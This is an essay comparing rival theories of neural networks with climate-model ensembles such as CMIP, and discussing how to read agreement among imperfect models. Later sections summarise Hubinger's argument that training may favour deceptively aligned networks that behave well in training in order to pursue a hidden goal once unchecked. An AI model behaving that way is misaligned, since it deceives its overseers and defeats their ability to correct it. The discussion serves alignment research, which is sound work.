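# Treating rival theories of neural networks as an ensemble, as climate science treats its models

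## Background: theories of neural networks and ensembles of climate models

Climate scientists study one planet with dozens of computer models, none of them fully right. They run the models through the same experiments, collect the results as an ensemble, and treat both the agreement and the spread among them as evidence about the future climate. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the systems behind current AI, are in a partly similar position because they have many theories of how networks learn and work, and these theories conflict or address different questions. It is an open question whether AI alignment researchers could treat their theories the way climate scientists treat their models.

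### Neural networks and the need to predict them

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers representing a text, image or other input, passes them through a series of layers, and outputs numbers representing an answer. Each layer multiplies and adds its inputs using adjustable numbers called weights, then applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing every negative value with zero. The intermediate values that an input produces are called activations. Large networks have hundreds of billions of weights, which nobody sets by hand.

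Training sets a network's weights, which start out random. A training program runs the network on examples, measures its error as a single number called the loss, and works out the gradient, which gives for each weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the size of the step. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in this procedure. The obstacle to understanding the network is complexity. The steps act on billions of variables that all affect one another, and a person who knows the update rule perfectly still does not know what procedure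 the finished network will use to get its answers.

Alignment research addresses that gap. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, define alignment as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants it to do. They argue that most current methods work indirectly, by shaping the network's training data. Developers add examples of good conduct, or use human ratings of the network's answers. But training data rarely single out one solution. Two networks can score equally well on the same data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently in situations the data did not cover. Ordinary testing has the same problem, since a test covers only the situations that somebody thought to include.

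Testing also requires an existing network, but developers must decide how to train a system before it exists. Nor can anyone safely stage some of the situations that matter most, such as one in which a very capable system has a real chance to do serious harm. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, therefore wants to estimate how often a network would behave catastrophically from facts about the algorithm it has learned, even if no sample has shown such behavior. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly wants researchers to understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. Both goals call for a theory in the ordinary scientific sense, a general account that carries over from existing networks to ones nobody has built yet.

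### The theories on offer

Several such accounts exist. Some describe training, some describe what a trained network contains, and some describe how it chooses what to do.

The most mathematical theories concern learning dynamics, the way a network's weights and behaviour change during training. They commonly treat layers as infinitely wide, because very large systems are often simpler to describe than medium-sized ones. The result depends on how fast the starting weights shrink as the width grows. In the kernel limit, also called the "lazy" regime, each weight hardly changes during training, but the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. Training then amounts to a form of linear regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel, and theorists can solve it exactly in simple cases. The feature-learning limit, or "rich" regime, divides the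 final layer's weights by the width instead of by its square root. The weights then have to change more, and the activations come to reflect the structure of the data.

The same small network can show either regime, depending on how its output is scaled. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a network with three. When the experimenters multiplied its output by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three target neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. The kernel limit is easier to analyse but less realistic. Networks in that limit do not learn features, and the theory often overestimates how much data a real network needs.

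Singular learning theory starts elsewhere. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe built it over more than two decades for systems, neural networks among them, in which many different settings of the weights can do the same job. It mostly treats learning as Bayesian inference, in which data shift probability among all possible settings of the weights, and leaves aside the step-by-step procedure that developers really use. Its central approximation, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present it, gives the region around each solution a score:

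n × ℓ + λ × log n

Here n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the solution's average loss, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is. Solutions in broad, flat basins of the loss have a low λ. Regions with a lower score are more probable.

In an invented example of the trade-off, a complicated solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a λ that is 10 higher. At 1,000 examples, the complicated solution gains 10 points for its better fit but takes a penalty of about 69 for its extra complexity, so the simple solution is much more probable. The complicated solution becomes more probable after roughly 9,100 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about the case where the simple solution is a misaligned shortcut and the complicated one is what the developers intended, because learning could then favour the shortcut for a while even though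 the intended behaviour fits the data better. Researchers dispute how far this applies to practical networks. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts the mathematics but argues that the finite size and high dimension of real networks limit its use.

The newest entry in this group is "learning mechanics", which is still more a research programme than a theory. Simon and colleagues use the name for a physics of training that they hope will predict coarse averages from first principles.

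Mechanistic interpretability takes the trained network as given and explains its behaviour by the features and computations inside it. A feature is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as that a passage is in French. According to the theory of linear features, each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so researchers can measure how strongly it is present by how far the activations point that way. A circuit is a group of features and connections that together carry out a task. Researchers have traced one that identifies the indirect object of a sentence, the person somebody gave something to. Simon and colleagues list the assumptions behind this work, including that a feature or circuit sits in an identifiable part of the network and matters for only a small share of inputs. They add that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

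One candidate for that definition comes from causal abstraction. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might describe what the network is doing and specifies which activations should hold each of the algorithm's variables. The researcher then changes those activations and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm implies. If it does not, the proposed explanation is wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) similarly defines the field to include only causal explanations that an experiment could refute. Parameter decomposition, a more recent approach, works on the weights instead of the activations. It looks for simpler components that add up to the network's weights, chosen so that the network needs only a few for any one input.

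The accounts of cognition are less formal, and they bear most directly on whether an AI system is safe. One account is that a capable network runs an explicit search, in which it represents an objective internally, evaluates possible actions and selects the one that scores best. Evan Hubinger (2022) defends this picture as useful in *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*, while granting that the truth is likely to be something weirder. Others expect a bundle of heuristics, or rules of thumb that work in the situations where they formed and serve no single goal. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues lean that way when they write that learned programs will often resemble collections of "partial programs and heuristics". A third account, the persona account, is that a network trained on a vast amount of human writing learns to imitate the many kinds of people who might have written it. On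 this account, later training makes one of those characters dominant, such as a helpful assistant, and the best way to predict the network's behaviour is to ask what that character would do.

These three pictures can lead to different predictions about the same network. Suppose a network has behaved well throughout training and can now, for the first time, act without anyone checking. If it searches for ways to reach an objective, and that objective is not quite the intended one, it may pursue it skilfully and against its developers' wishes. If it is a bundle of heuristics, it would more likely behave erratically, competent in some situations and senseless in others. If it is a persona, it would keep acting in character, whether that character is good or bad. A developer choosing safeguards today would choose differently depending on which picture was right.

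### Climate models and the three kinds of uncertainty

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land surface and ice, and how they affect one another. It divides the Earth into grid cells, which in 2021 typically measured about 150 kilometres across, according to *Philosophy of Climate science*. It uses equations for the motion of fluids and the conservation of mass and energy to calculate how heat, air and water vapour move between cells, in time steps of about 10 to 30 minutes. Simulating a century can take a supercomputer weeks or months.

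Many important processes happen within a single cell. Clouds, the standard example, are far smaller than 150 kilometres, yet they affect how much sunlight the Earth absorbs. Modellers represent them with a parameterisation, a formula that estimates the combined effect of the clouds in a cell from quantities the model does compute, such as the cell's temperature and humidity. The formula is based partly on physical theory and partly on observations. It also contains constants that modellers adjust, often by trial and error, to make the whole model fit the observed climate better.

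The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* counts a few dozen state-of-the-art models at modelling centres around the world. There are so many because scientists only partly understand some climate processes, limited computing power forces them to simplify even what they do understand, and different groups simplify in different ways. Some models exceed a million lines of code. Most grew out of earlier ones, and models at different centres sometimes share code, so they are not fully independent. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that the record of past climate has not allowed anyone to rank the models unambiguously or to name a best one. The philosopher Wendy Parker calls the field's acceptance of this situation "model pluralism".

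Climate scientists distinguish several reasons a projection might be wrong and study each with a different kind of ensemble. *Uncertainty*, a teaching chapter from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), describes them.

Initial-condition uncertainty arises because the climate system is chaotic, so small differences in the starting state grow. Scientists measure it by running one model many times from slightly different starting points. The effect can be large for a single region. In two runs of the same model under the same emissions scenario, average temperatures in northern South America for 2081–2100 differed by 1°C purely because of the climate's internal fluctuations.

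Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the values of a model's constants, such as the one that governs how readily cloud droplets turn into rain. Scientists again use a single model, but they vary its constants across their plausible ranges.

Structural uncertainty is about which equations or mechanisms are right in the first place. Varying the constants of one model cannot reveal it, since every version has the same equations. Scientists study it by comparing models that different groups have built, chiefly through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, or CMIP, whose seventh phase Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, describe. A graph from the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, puts two of these ensembles side by side: 39 different models from CMIP's sixth phase, and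 50 runs of a single Canadian one. The 39 do not necessarily span everything that could be true. NCAR warns that such a collection may miss part of the structural uncertainty, because the models are not entirely independent and represent some processes poorly or not at all. (Projections also depend on future emissions, but that is uncertainty about human choices and not about the climate.)

The same distinctions apply to neural networks. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can produce different networks, much as two runs of a climate model drift apart. A theory may also have the right form but the wrong constants; in singular learning theory, for instance, researchers have to estimate λ. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which theory to use, such as whether the kernel limit describes a given training run, or whether the trained network searches, follows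 rules of thumb or plays a character. Repeating the run a thousand times with new random starting weights would measure the first kind of uncertainty very well, but it would not by itself settle which theory is right.

### The question

Alignment researchers might be able to deal with their structural uncertainty as climate scientists do, by using many theories to answer the same questions, recording the answers in a common form, and drawing conclusions from all of them instead of from a favourite theory. No one appears to have worked out such a proposal. The closest thing to one in alignment is Hubinger's short post, which recommends building many independent accounts of how a network works and checking whether their predictions converge. In climate science, *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from CMIP for understanding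 AI, but it is about the machine learning that climate scientists use as a tool and does not discuss rival theories of networks.

Philosophers of interpretability have come close to the ensemble idea. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) disputes the common assumption that a network has one natural breakdown into parts, and suggests that understanding may require several overlapping accounts, each suited to a different purpose. This supports having many theories but leaves open what to do when they disagree about a fact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that interpretability has no universal method for judging which explanations are good.

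Climate models are easier to compare with one another than theories of neural networks are, but harder to test. They share a core of well-tested physics and give their results in the same quantities, such as temperature and rainfall. Among theories of neural networks, the kernel limit gives an error rate, a circuit explains one behaviour of one network, and the persona account gives a forecast in words. Climate scientists have only one planet and must wait decades to check a projection, whereas a researcher with enough computing power can train another network next week and look inside it.

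People who face many imperfect accounts of one system have proposed five ways of using them:

- Trust what the accounts agree on, provided that they reach it from different assumptions.
- Give more weight to accounts that have predicted well and that do not merely repeat one another.
- Keep the whole range of answers, without averaging, and look for decisions that hold up across it.
- Find experiments on which the accounts disagree, and drop those that fail.
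- Work towards a single theory in which the present ones turn out to be special cases or parts.

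## How climate science compares its models

Most of these approaches require the accounts to first address the same question in comparable terms. Climate scientists have spent about three decades arranging this for their models. Some details of their procedure depend on every model being a program that accepts the same inputs, which matters for the analogy with theories of neural networks.

CMIP compares models of the whole climate system. It followed an exercise in the early 1990s that compared atmosphere-only models. It is part of the World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates the field internationally, and IPCC reports have drawn on it throughout its history. About 25 models took part in the third phase, in the 2000s, and the official count for the sixth is more than 100. In the sixth phase, CMIP also introduced a small set of compulsory experiments and endorsed 22 further model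 comparisons proposed by groups of researchers, on topics such as cloud feedbacks and soil moisture. The European Space Agency has hosted a permanent office for the project since 2022, according to CMIP (2025).

### The baseline experiments

A modelling centre that wants to take part must first run the DECK (Diagnosis, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, German for "climate"). Dunne and colleagues describe eight DECK experiments for the seventh phase.

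| Experiment | Set-up | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| amip | Atmosphere only, with the observed sea temperatures and sea ice of 1979–2021 | Errors that do not come from the simulated ocean |
| piControl | Full model under constant conditions of 1850, for 400 years or more | The model's own fluctuations and any slow drift |
| abrupt-4xCO2 | Full model with four times the CO2 from the first day, for 300 years | The eventual warming and the feedbacks behind it |
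| 1pctCO2 | Full model with CO2 rising by 1% a year, for 150 years | The warming while CO2 is still rising |
| historical | Full model with the estimated influences of 1850–2021 | How well the model reproduces the observed record |
| piClim-control | Atmosphere only, with the model's own pre-industrial sea temperatures and ice, for 30 years | A baseline for the two experiments below |
| piClim-anthro | The same, with the human influences of 2021 | The energy that all human influences together trap |
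| piClim-4xCO2 | The same, with four times the CO2 | The energy that the CO2 alone traps |

Researchers learn most from the differences between runs. A control run, which keeps conditions fixed at 1850 levels, still warms and cools a little, and it may drift because the model's deep ocean can take thousands of years to settle. The run with quadrupled CO2 starts from a point at least a century into the control run, so that researchers can subtract the control and isolate the effect of the CO2.

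A simple energy budget explains why models differ in the size of that effect:

N = F − α × ΔT

F, the forcing, is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the CO2 traps before the planet has warmed. ΔT is the warming so far, α is the extra energy that the planet loses to space for each degree of warming, and N is the imbalance that remains. Warming stops when N reaches zero, so the final warming is F/α. For a doubling of CO2, climate scientists call this the equilibrium climate sensitivity. If two models both have a forcing of 4 watts per square metre for a doubling, but α is 1.6 in one and 0.8 in the other, their sensitivities are 2.5°C and 5°C.

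The runs with fixed sea temperatures measure F, because ΔT stays close to zero. The quadrupled-CO2 run gives α, from the rate at which N falls as the model warms. Dunne and colleagues recommend 300 years for this run, twice the earlier length, because a longer run gives a more reliable estimate of the final warming. These figures let a researcher tell whether two models disagree about how much energy the gas traps or about how the planet responds. The historical run alone is not enough to tell, because a model with strong forcing and a weak response can produce the same past warming as one with weak forcing and a strong response.

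### Inputs, outputs and the archive

The comparison works only if the models receive the same inputs. CMIP therefore supplies standard files for outside influences on the climate, including the concentrations of 43 gases, emissions from human activity, land use, the sun's output and volcanic eruptions. The rules extend to details such as the volcanic haze in the control run, which modellers set to the 1850–2021 average because a mismatch with the historical run could cause a drift.

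The modelling groups still make some choices themselves. They tune their models in their own ways before the control run, and CMIP has no specific requirements for how they bring a model to a steady state. They can also either prescribe the CO2 concentration or prescribe emissions and let the model calculate how much CO2 stays in the air. If every model receives the same concentrations, differences in how much carbon their forests and oceans absorb do not affect the temperature results, so the ensemble's temperature range leaves out that uncertainty. In the sixth phase, the models that worked from emissions simulated CO2 levels for 2014 that ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high. The seventh phase encourages runs from emissions, which should represent the uncertainty in the Earth system better, according to *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*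 (2026).

The output has a standard form too. CMIP starts from a list of 132 widely useful variables. For the seventh phase, groups with 106 authors from 25 countries drew up the fuller request. Files must follow common conventions for names, units and descriptions. Centres publish them on the Earth System Grid Federation, a network of data servers with free public access, so a researcher without a supercomputer can test an idea on dozens of models. CMIP now requires a short standard description of each model, because users had complained that this information was scattered across articles, websites and databases.

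### Optional experiments, costs and evaluation

Everything beyond the baseline is optional. This is partly a reaction to the sixth phase, when the requests from the 22 endorsed projects looked to modelling centres like one enormous demand, and many centres tried to finish it all in time for the IPCC. For the seventh phase, CMIP recommends a shorter list, the Assessment Fast Track, which should supply the next IPCC report. Its scenarios for future emissions run from a high one, in which governments abandon current climate policies, to a very low one, in which rapid cuts hold warming to about 1.5°C. Dunne and colleagues encourage centres to start with the two ends of this range. Other runs repeat the historical period with only greenhouse gases, only aerosols (fine particles such as those from burning coal) or only natural influences, so researchers can work out how much each contributed to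 the observed warming.

All this takes a lot of computing. The recommended lengths of the baseline runs add up to about 1,020 simulated years with the full model, and the three experiments with a single kind of influence add another 1,548. Dunne and colleagues acknowledge that modelling centres do most of this work, whereas the people who analyse the output get the scientific credit. They advise organisers to invite the data providers to be co-authors, especially on early papers, and to try an experiment on at least one model before asking everyone else to run it. Funding is another weakness, because it comes in bursts from national programmes with different priorities. An intercomparison of theories of neural networks would probably have the same problem with credit, because working out what a theory implies for somebody else's experiment takes time, and the organisers might well get the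 credit for the resulting paper.

Evaluation is the final step, and until recently it was slow and uneven. Each centre checked its own models with its own methods, and the results often came too late for the IPCC's authors. *Rapid Evaluation Framework for the CMIP7 Assessment Fast Track* (Hoffman, Hassler and colleagues, 2026) describes software that starts when a centre publishes a run, compares it with observations and puts the results on a public website. Four existing packages do the calculations, on subjects from sea ice to soil carbon. The framework does not directly rank the models, and users have to decide which suit their purpose.

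The designers left ocean heat content out of the framework's first version because none of the four packages had code for it. The software can calculate each model's climate sensitivity but has no observed value to compare it with. A high score on the available tests therefore doesn't show whether a model's sensitivity is right, which is one of the things people most want to know.

The seventh phase is still at an early stage. The ESA Climate Office's *New tool accelerates climate model assessment* reported that the evaluation framework was released while centres were still finalising their models. *All things CMIP7* (2026), a notice from the European modelling project EERIE, records a seminar on 16 November at which scientists discussed some of the first results. CLIVAR, an international programme on the ocean and climate, has scheduled a workshop for January 2027 to analyse the runs available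 by then, ahead of an IPCC deadline on 15 March.

### Reading the ensemble

Researchers usually summarise the archive by the mean across the models and the spread around it. In some applications the mean predicts better than any single model, because some of the models' errors cancel. But averaging can also create a pattern that no model produced. If two models put a narrow band of heavy rain in different places, their average shows a wide band of moderate rain. For this reason, Knutti (2010), in *The end of model democracy?*, doubts that an average across models has a clear physical meaning.

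The models in an ensemble are the ones that centres decided to submit, not a random sample of possible climates, so their spread can't be read as a probability distribution. If 20 of 25 models warm by more than 3°C under some scenario, it doesn't follow that the chance of such warming is 80%. Knutti describes the sample as "neither random nor systematic". Most groups submit only their best model, they all calibrate to the same observations, and nobody deliberately builds an extreme one. He also suspects some social pressure, because when nobody can measure a quantity, such as climate sensitivity, it is more comfortable to report a value close to everyone else's. The real uncertainty may therefore be wider than the spread.

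In recent decades the western tropical Pacific has warmed strongly while the eastern part has cooled slightly, the opposite of what the models produce on average. Dunne and colleagues report that the observed trends there and in the Southern Ocean lie at the edge of the range of the sixth-phase models or outside it, even though there are more than 100 of them.

How much confidence a large ensemble deserves also depends on a statistical assumption. One approach treats each model as the truth plus an error. If the errors are independent, the error of the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so the mean of 25 models with typical errors of 1°C would be off by only about 0.2°C. The other approach treats the real climate as one more member of the ensemble. Adding models then does not keep bringing the mean closer to the truth, and the uncertainty stays near 1°C. Knutti thinks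 the shrinkage under the first assumption is unlikely to be meaningful for a large ensemble, partly because the models share code and errors. A count of theories of neural networks would be an even worse guide to probability, since the number of theories of a given type depends on how many researchers find that type interesting.

Climate scientists nevertheless gave all models equal weight for years, a practice known as model democracy. The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, in 2007, relied largely on simple averages. The climate scientist Vladimir Kattsov had spoken of the end of model democracy at an IPCC meeting the year before.

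Knutti took up the phrase and asked whether the field was ready to move on. He pointed out that giving every model equal weight ignores differences in quality and counts near-copies as independent. He compared counting near-copies to planning a garden party by reading the weather forecast in three newspapers that all took it from the same source. There was also some evidence that selecting models could help. For rainfall in Australia's Murray-Darling basin, the models that reproduced the present climate well gave more similar projections, so leaving out the poor ones narrowed the spread.

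But Knutti did not think that this success would generalise easily. Since a climate projection takes decades to check, scientists have to judge models on present and past climate, and in most cases a model's performance there is only weakly related to its projection. A good match may also result from tuning. Models have reproduced the observed warming with different combinations of sensitivity and aerosol cooling, so some of them must get the right answer for the wrong reason. He expected researchers to agree more easily on discarding a few models with obvious physical faults than on choosing the best one.

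He was just as worried about the opposite mistake, rewarding agreement. Models might then converge through tuning and peer pressure without anybody understanding the climate better, and he thought scientists would learn more from an extreme model that might fail than from another one in the middle. Researchers have since developed formulas that weight models by skill and independence, but just before the sixth phase, Collins still called interpreting the ensemble a "thorny problem" in *Still weighting to break the model democracy*.

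### The hot models

Knutti had also predicted that more realistic models would not narrow the range of projections much and might even widen it. In the sixth phase's first results, some models had distinctly higher climate sensitivities than their predecessors. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) cites two proposed causes: stronger amplification of warming by clouds and how the models represent aerosols. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather told Climate Foresight, in *The “hot model” problem*, that about 20% of the models warmed by 5°C or more for a doubling of CO2. CESM2, an American model, had a sensitivity of 5.2°C. A version of the Norwegian model NorESM2 had one of the lowest, 2.5°C, although its atmospheric component is very close to CESM2's.

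A minority of this size noticeably changes an equal-weight average. If eight models have a sensitivity of 3°C and two have 5.5°C, the average is 3.5°C. The IPCC had to decide whether the extra warming was real or an error in the models.

According to Lange's *Too Hot To Be True* (2022), the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report stopped treating the models' temperature projections as equally plausible. The IPCC combined the projections with evidence from outside the ensemble: evidence about ancient climates, measurements of surface temperature and ocean heat, and models of individual physical processes. It did this partly with emulators, simple and fast models that imitate the large ones, and published the result as "assessed" warming. Reason's *Climate Change*, a magazine article about the episode, reports that the assessed figures were between 0.2 and 0.7°C lower than they would otherwise have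 been, depending on the scenario. BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?* describes the change as the IPCC ending model democracy.

The solution worked for global temperature, but researchers who use the archive to study floods or crops need daily rainfall for a particular region, which assessed warming does not provide. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* explains that these researchers still have to work with the output of individual models. Hausfather and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations*, therefore urged the rest of the field to follow the IPCC and stop using a simple average of all the models as its main projection.

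Other climate scientists objected, including Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Climate impact assessments should not discount `hot' models*. One reason to keep these models, defended in *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement*, is that researchers can use them to explore what would happen if sensitivity did turn out to be very high. Another is that sensitivity is only one property of a model. Dunne and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found that many of the hot models scored very well on other measures, and that many measures of practical interest had no correlation with sensitivity. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the evidence against a hot model is evidence against its global temperature projection and may have no bearing on how well the model simulates a monsoon.

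The organisers of the seventh phase considered choosing the participating models in advance but decided against it, because a model that looks redundant may behave quite differently from its relatives once it runs the experiments, as NorESM2 did. Every model can still take part, and scientists judge afterwards which results to trust. Theories of neural networks could go through the same two stages. But the IPCC could correct its ensemble only because it had evidence about warming from outside the ensemble. AI researchers may not have comparable evidence about the dangerous situations they cannot safely stage.

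### Tracing errors to components

Giving less weight to a hot model does not explain why it is hot. O'Loughlin and colleagues argue that scientists have reason to trust models when they can attribute the models' successes and failures to particular parts, and that comparing models has repeatedly let them do this. They distinguish three levels of understanding. Instrumental understanding is knowing how well a model performs on a test. Statistical understanding is knowing how its outputs vary with its inputs. Component-level understanding is knowing which part of the model produced a result, and it is most useful when something goes wrong, because modellers then know what to repair.

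Their clearest case comes from the atmospheric comparison that preceded CMIP. In 1995 Peter Gleckler and colleagues used the output of those models to calculate how much heat the oceans must be carrying, and in what direction. The result was wrong in the Southern Hemisphere, where heat appeared to flow north, towards the equator. The researchers suspected the clouds, because the models were already known to differ in how clouds affected the energy reaching the surface. When they replaced the simulated effect of clouds with observed values, the calculated heat flowed towards the pole, as it should. The error in ocean heat flow therefore came from the models' treatment of clouds.

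A more recent example is CESM2, which became unstable when researchers used it to simulate the last ice age, though the previous version had not. When they restored the older scheme for cloud microphysics, which represents droplets and ice crystals, the model ran normally again. This helped them trace the problem to incorrect settings for the concentrations of those particles. The problem had not appeared in the standard CMIP runs. A common protocol makes models comparable, but it can miss faults that appear only in conditions it doesn't include.

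This kind of diagnosis has limits because the parts of a climate model interact continuously. The model's behaviour is not the sum of what each part would do alone, and one component may not fully explain a property such as climate sensitivity. Even so, work on single components has reduced some important uncertainties. In 2001 the IPCC could not say whether changes in clouds would amplify or dampen global warming. Modellers then improved their treatment of low clouds, and the Sixth Assessment Report stated with high confidence that changes in clouds would amplify warming.

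O'Loughlin and colleagues recommend the same standard for the neural networks that climate scientists increasingly use. The usual tools for explaining a network relate its outputs to its inputs, which gives only statistical understanding, and different tools can give incompatible explanations of the same prediction. In one study they cite, 84% of the practitioners interviewed had met such disagreements in their daily work. In the online part of the study, 86% of responses showed people either resolving the disagreement by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or not knowing what to do.

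Climate scientists prefer networks with parts whose function is known. Tom Beucler and colleagues, for example, built a network to imitate the rising and sinking of air in a climate model, and gave it layers that force its outputs to conserve energy and water. A network without these layers was more accurate in the climate it was trained on, but the one with them did better in a climate 4°C warmer. A third network, which was only penalized in training for breaking the conservation laws, also did well in the warmer climate. Building the laws into the layers was therefore not essential for doing well, but it made the reason the network did well much easier to identify.

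O'Loughlin (2026), in *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science*, adds that component-level understanding lets scientists answer more what-if questions, such as whether an instability would persist if one module were changed. He proposes intercomparison projects designed for this kind of diagnosis. The proposal is a conference abstract and reports no trial of the idea, but something similar seems feasible for theories of neural networks, with assumptions in place of components. For instance, when the kernel limit overestimates how much data a network needs, researchers could rescale the network's output so that its weights move more or less during training. If the theory's error grew as the weights moved further, that would suggest the error comes from assuming that they barely move.

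## Trusting what independent theories agree on

When several imperfect models give the same answer, they may share either a truth or a mistake. The case for trusting their agreement is that a shared mistake becomes less likely as the models become more varied. If so, even a collection of false theories could be useful, as long as their errors differ.

### Levins's robust theorems

The biologist Richard Levins gave this idea its best-known form in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He wanted to understand populations whose genes, numbers and surroundings all change at once. A faithful model might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Simpler models are manageable but partly false, and a biologist with only one of them can't easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from a simplification.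 Levins therefore recommended using several models of the same problem that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and used the term "robust theorem" for a result that all the models reach.

His main example is the theorem that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they can live in a wide range of conditions. This happens because growth multiplies over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a specialist leaves 2 offspring in wet conditions and 0.2 in dry ones, while a generalist leaves 1 in both. If half the habitat is always wet and half always dry, the specialist averages 1.1 and outgrows the generalist. But if the whole habitat alternates between wet and dry years, the specialist's population is multiplied by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 every two years, and it dies out.

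Levins reached the theorem in three ways. The first model has two distinct environments and a set of body types, each suited to some point between them. The second has a continuous range of environments and a fixed total of fitness to spread across them; when conditions vary over time, the best population spreads its fitness in proportion to how often each condition occurs. In both models, Levins looked for the best possible population without considering whether inheritance could produce it. To address this shared gap, he built a third model around a gene with two variants. The theorem still held, as long as the environment varied enough.

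He also gave an example of misleading agreement. In a standard equation for population growth, species that multiply faster have smaller average populations, and a more complex model with many predators and prey gives the same result. But in both models, the growth rate also determines how quickly a population crashes once it grows too large. Biologists never meant the growth rate to include that, and real species may not behave that way. Adding some outside predation to the simple equation can reverse the result.

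A short calculation shows why agreement is still attractive as evidence. Suppose each theory answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, the theories' mistakes are independent, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If two theories agree, their answer has an 84% chance of being right. If four agree, the chance is about 97%. The theories don't have to describe the mechanism correctly, but each has to do better than chance on the question. If two theories are each right only 40% of the time, an answer they agree on has only a 31% chance of being right.

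### Two accounts of training that predict deception

Hubinger recommends the same strategy for neural networks in *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*. He prefers specific accounts, even though they are probably false, because the safer guess that a network does something weirder yields no predictions.

Hubinger's example comes from his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). A deceptively aligned network has a goal of its own and behaves well in training because good behaviour helps it to pursue that goal later. During training it behaves just like a network that has the intended goal, so developers can't tell from its behaviour which one they have. Hubinger asks which one training is more likely to produce. That depends on the inductive biases of training, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Researchers understand these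 biases poorly, so he works through two accounts of them.

On the first account, training has high path dependence, so different runs can end in very different networks, depending on what each learned early on. Researchers repeatedly trained the language network BERT on the same data and found that the resulting copies sometimes handled new tasks very differently. On the second account, path dependence is low, and similar runs all converge on the simplest solution. Evidence for this includes grokking, in which a network trained on an arithmetic task does badly on new examples for a long time and then learns the exact method. Chris Mingard and colleagues also found that the usual training procedure reaches a given solution about as often as drawing weights at random and keeping those that fit the data. Hubinger leans slightly towards the second account.

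Under each account, he compares three kinds of network. The first has the developers' goal as its own. The second, which he calls corrigibly aligned, aims to find out what the developers want and do it. The third is deceptive.

If path dependence is high, the outcome depends on which kind of network is easiest to reach. Early in training, a network picks up rough stand-ins for the intended goal. In the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, an AI system learned to go right instead of to get the coin. To give a network exactly the intended goal, training would have to perfect these stand-ins before the network understood that it was in training. Hubinger considers that order unlikely, because each further correction brings less improvement, while learning about the world keeps improving performance. The corrigible network needs an accurate pointer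 to what the developers want, which is also hard to achieve. A duckling finds its mother by following the first thing it sees, but this pointer fails if it sees a person first. The deceptive network needs only a small change that turns a stand-in into a long-term goal. If a network aims to collect as many coins as possible over the long run, and understands training, it has a reason to do whatever training rewards until it can safely do something else. Its performance improves at once, and training then puts little pressure on the goal to change.

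If path dependence is low, the route training takes doesn't matter, so Hubinger compares how simple and how fast the finished networks are. A network with the intended goal has to encode that goal in full, and the corrigible one has to encode a pointer to it. The deceptive one can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one, and its advantage in simplicity grows as the developers' goal gets more complicated. Speed favours the other two, since a deceptive network has to work out that pretending serves its goal. Hubinger does not expect this to help much. He cites a translation experiment in which the networks only just large enough to fit their training data did worst on new data, and he concludes that developers will avoid networks selected for speed.

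Deception is therefore the default outcome under both accounts, and Hubinger thinks their agreement lends "a lot of credence" to the prediction. He does not claim that either account is accurate. The two are ends of a continuum, he considers only one plausible route to each kind of network, and he expects reality to be "a complex mess".

### What agreement can establish

The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to this kind of inference in 1993. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, summarises their argument as three cases. If scientists know that one of their models is true, and all of them imply a result, that result is true. If they know that every model is false, or don't know whether any is true, the shared implication proves nothing. Modellers are nearly always in one of the last two situations, and Orzack and Sober worried that modellers were claiming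 knowledge about the world without observing it.

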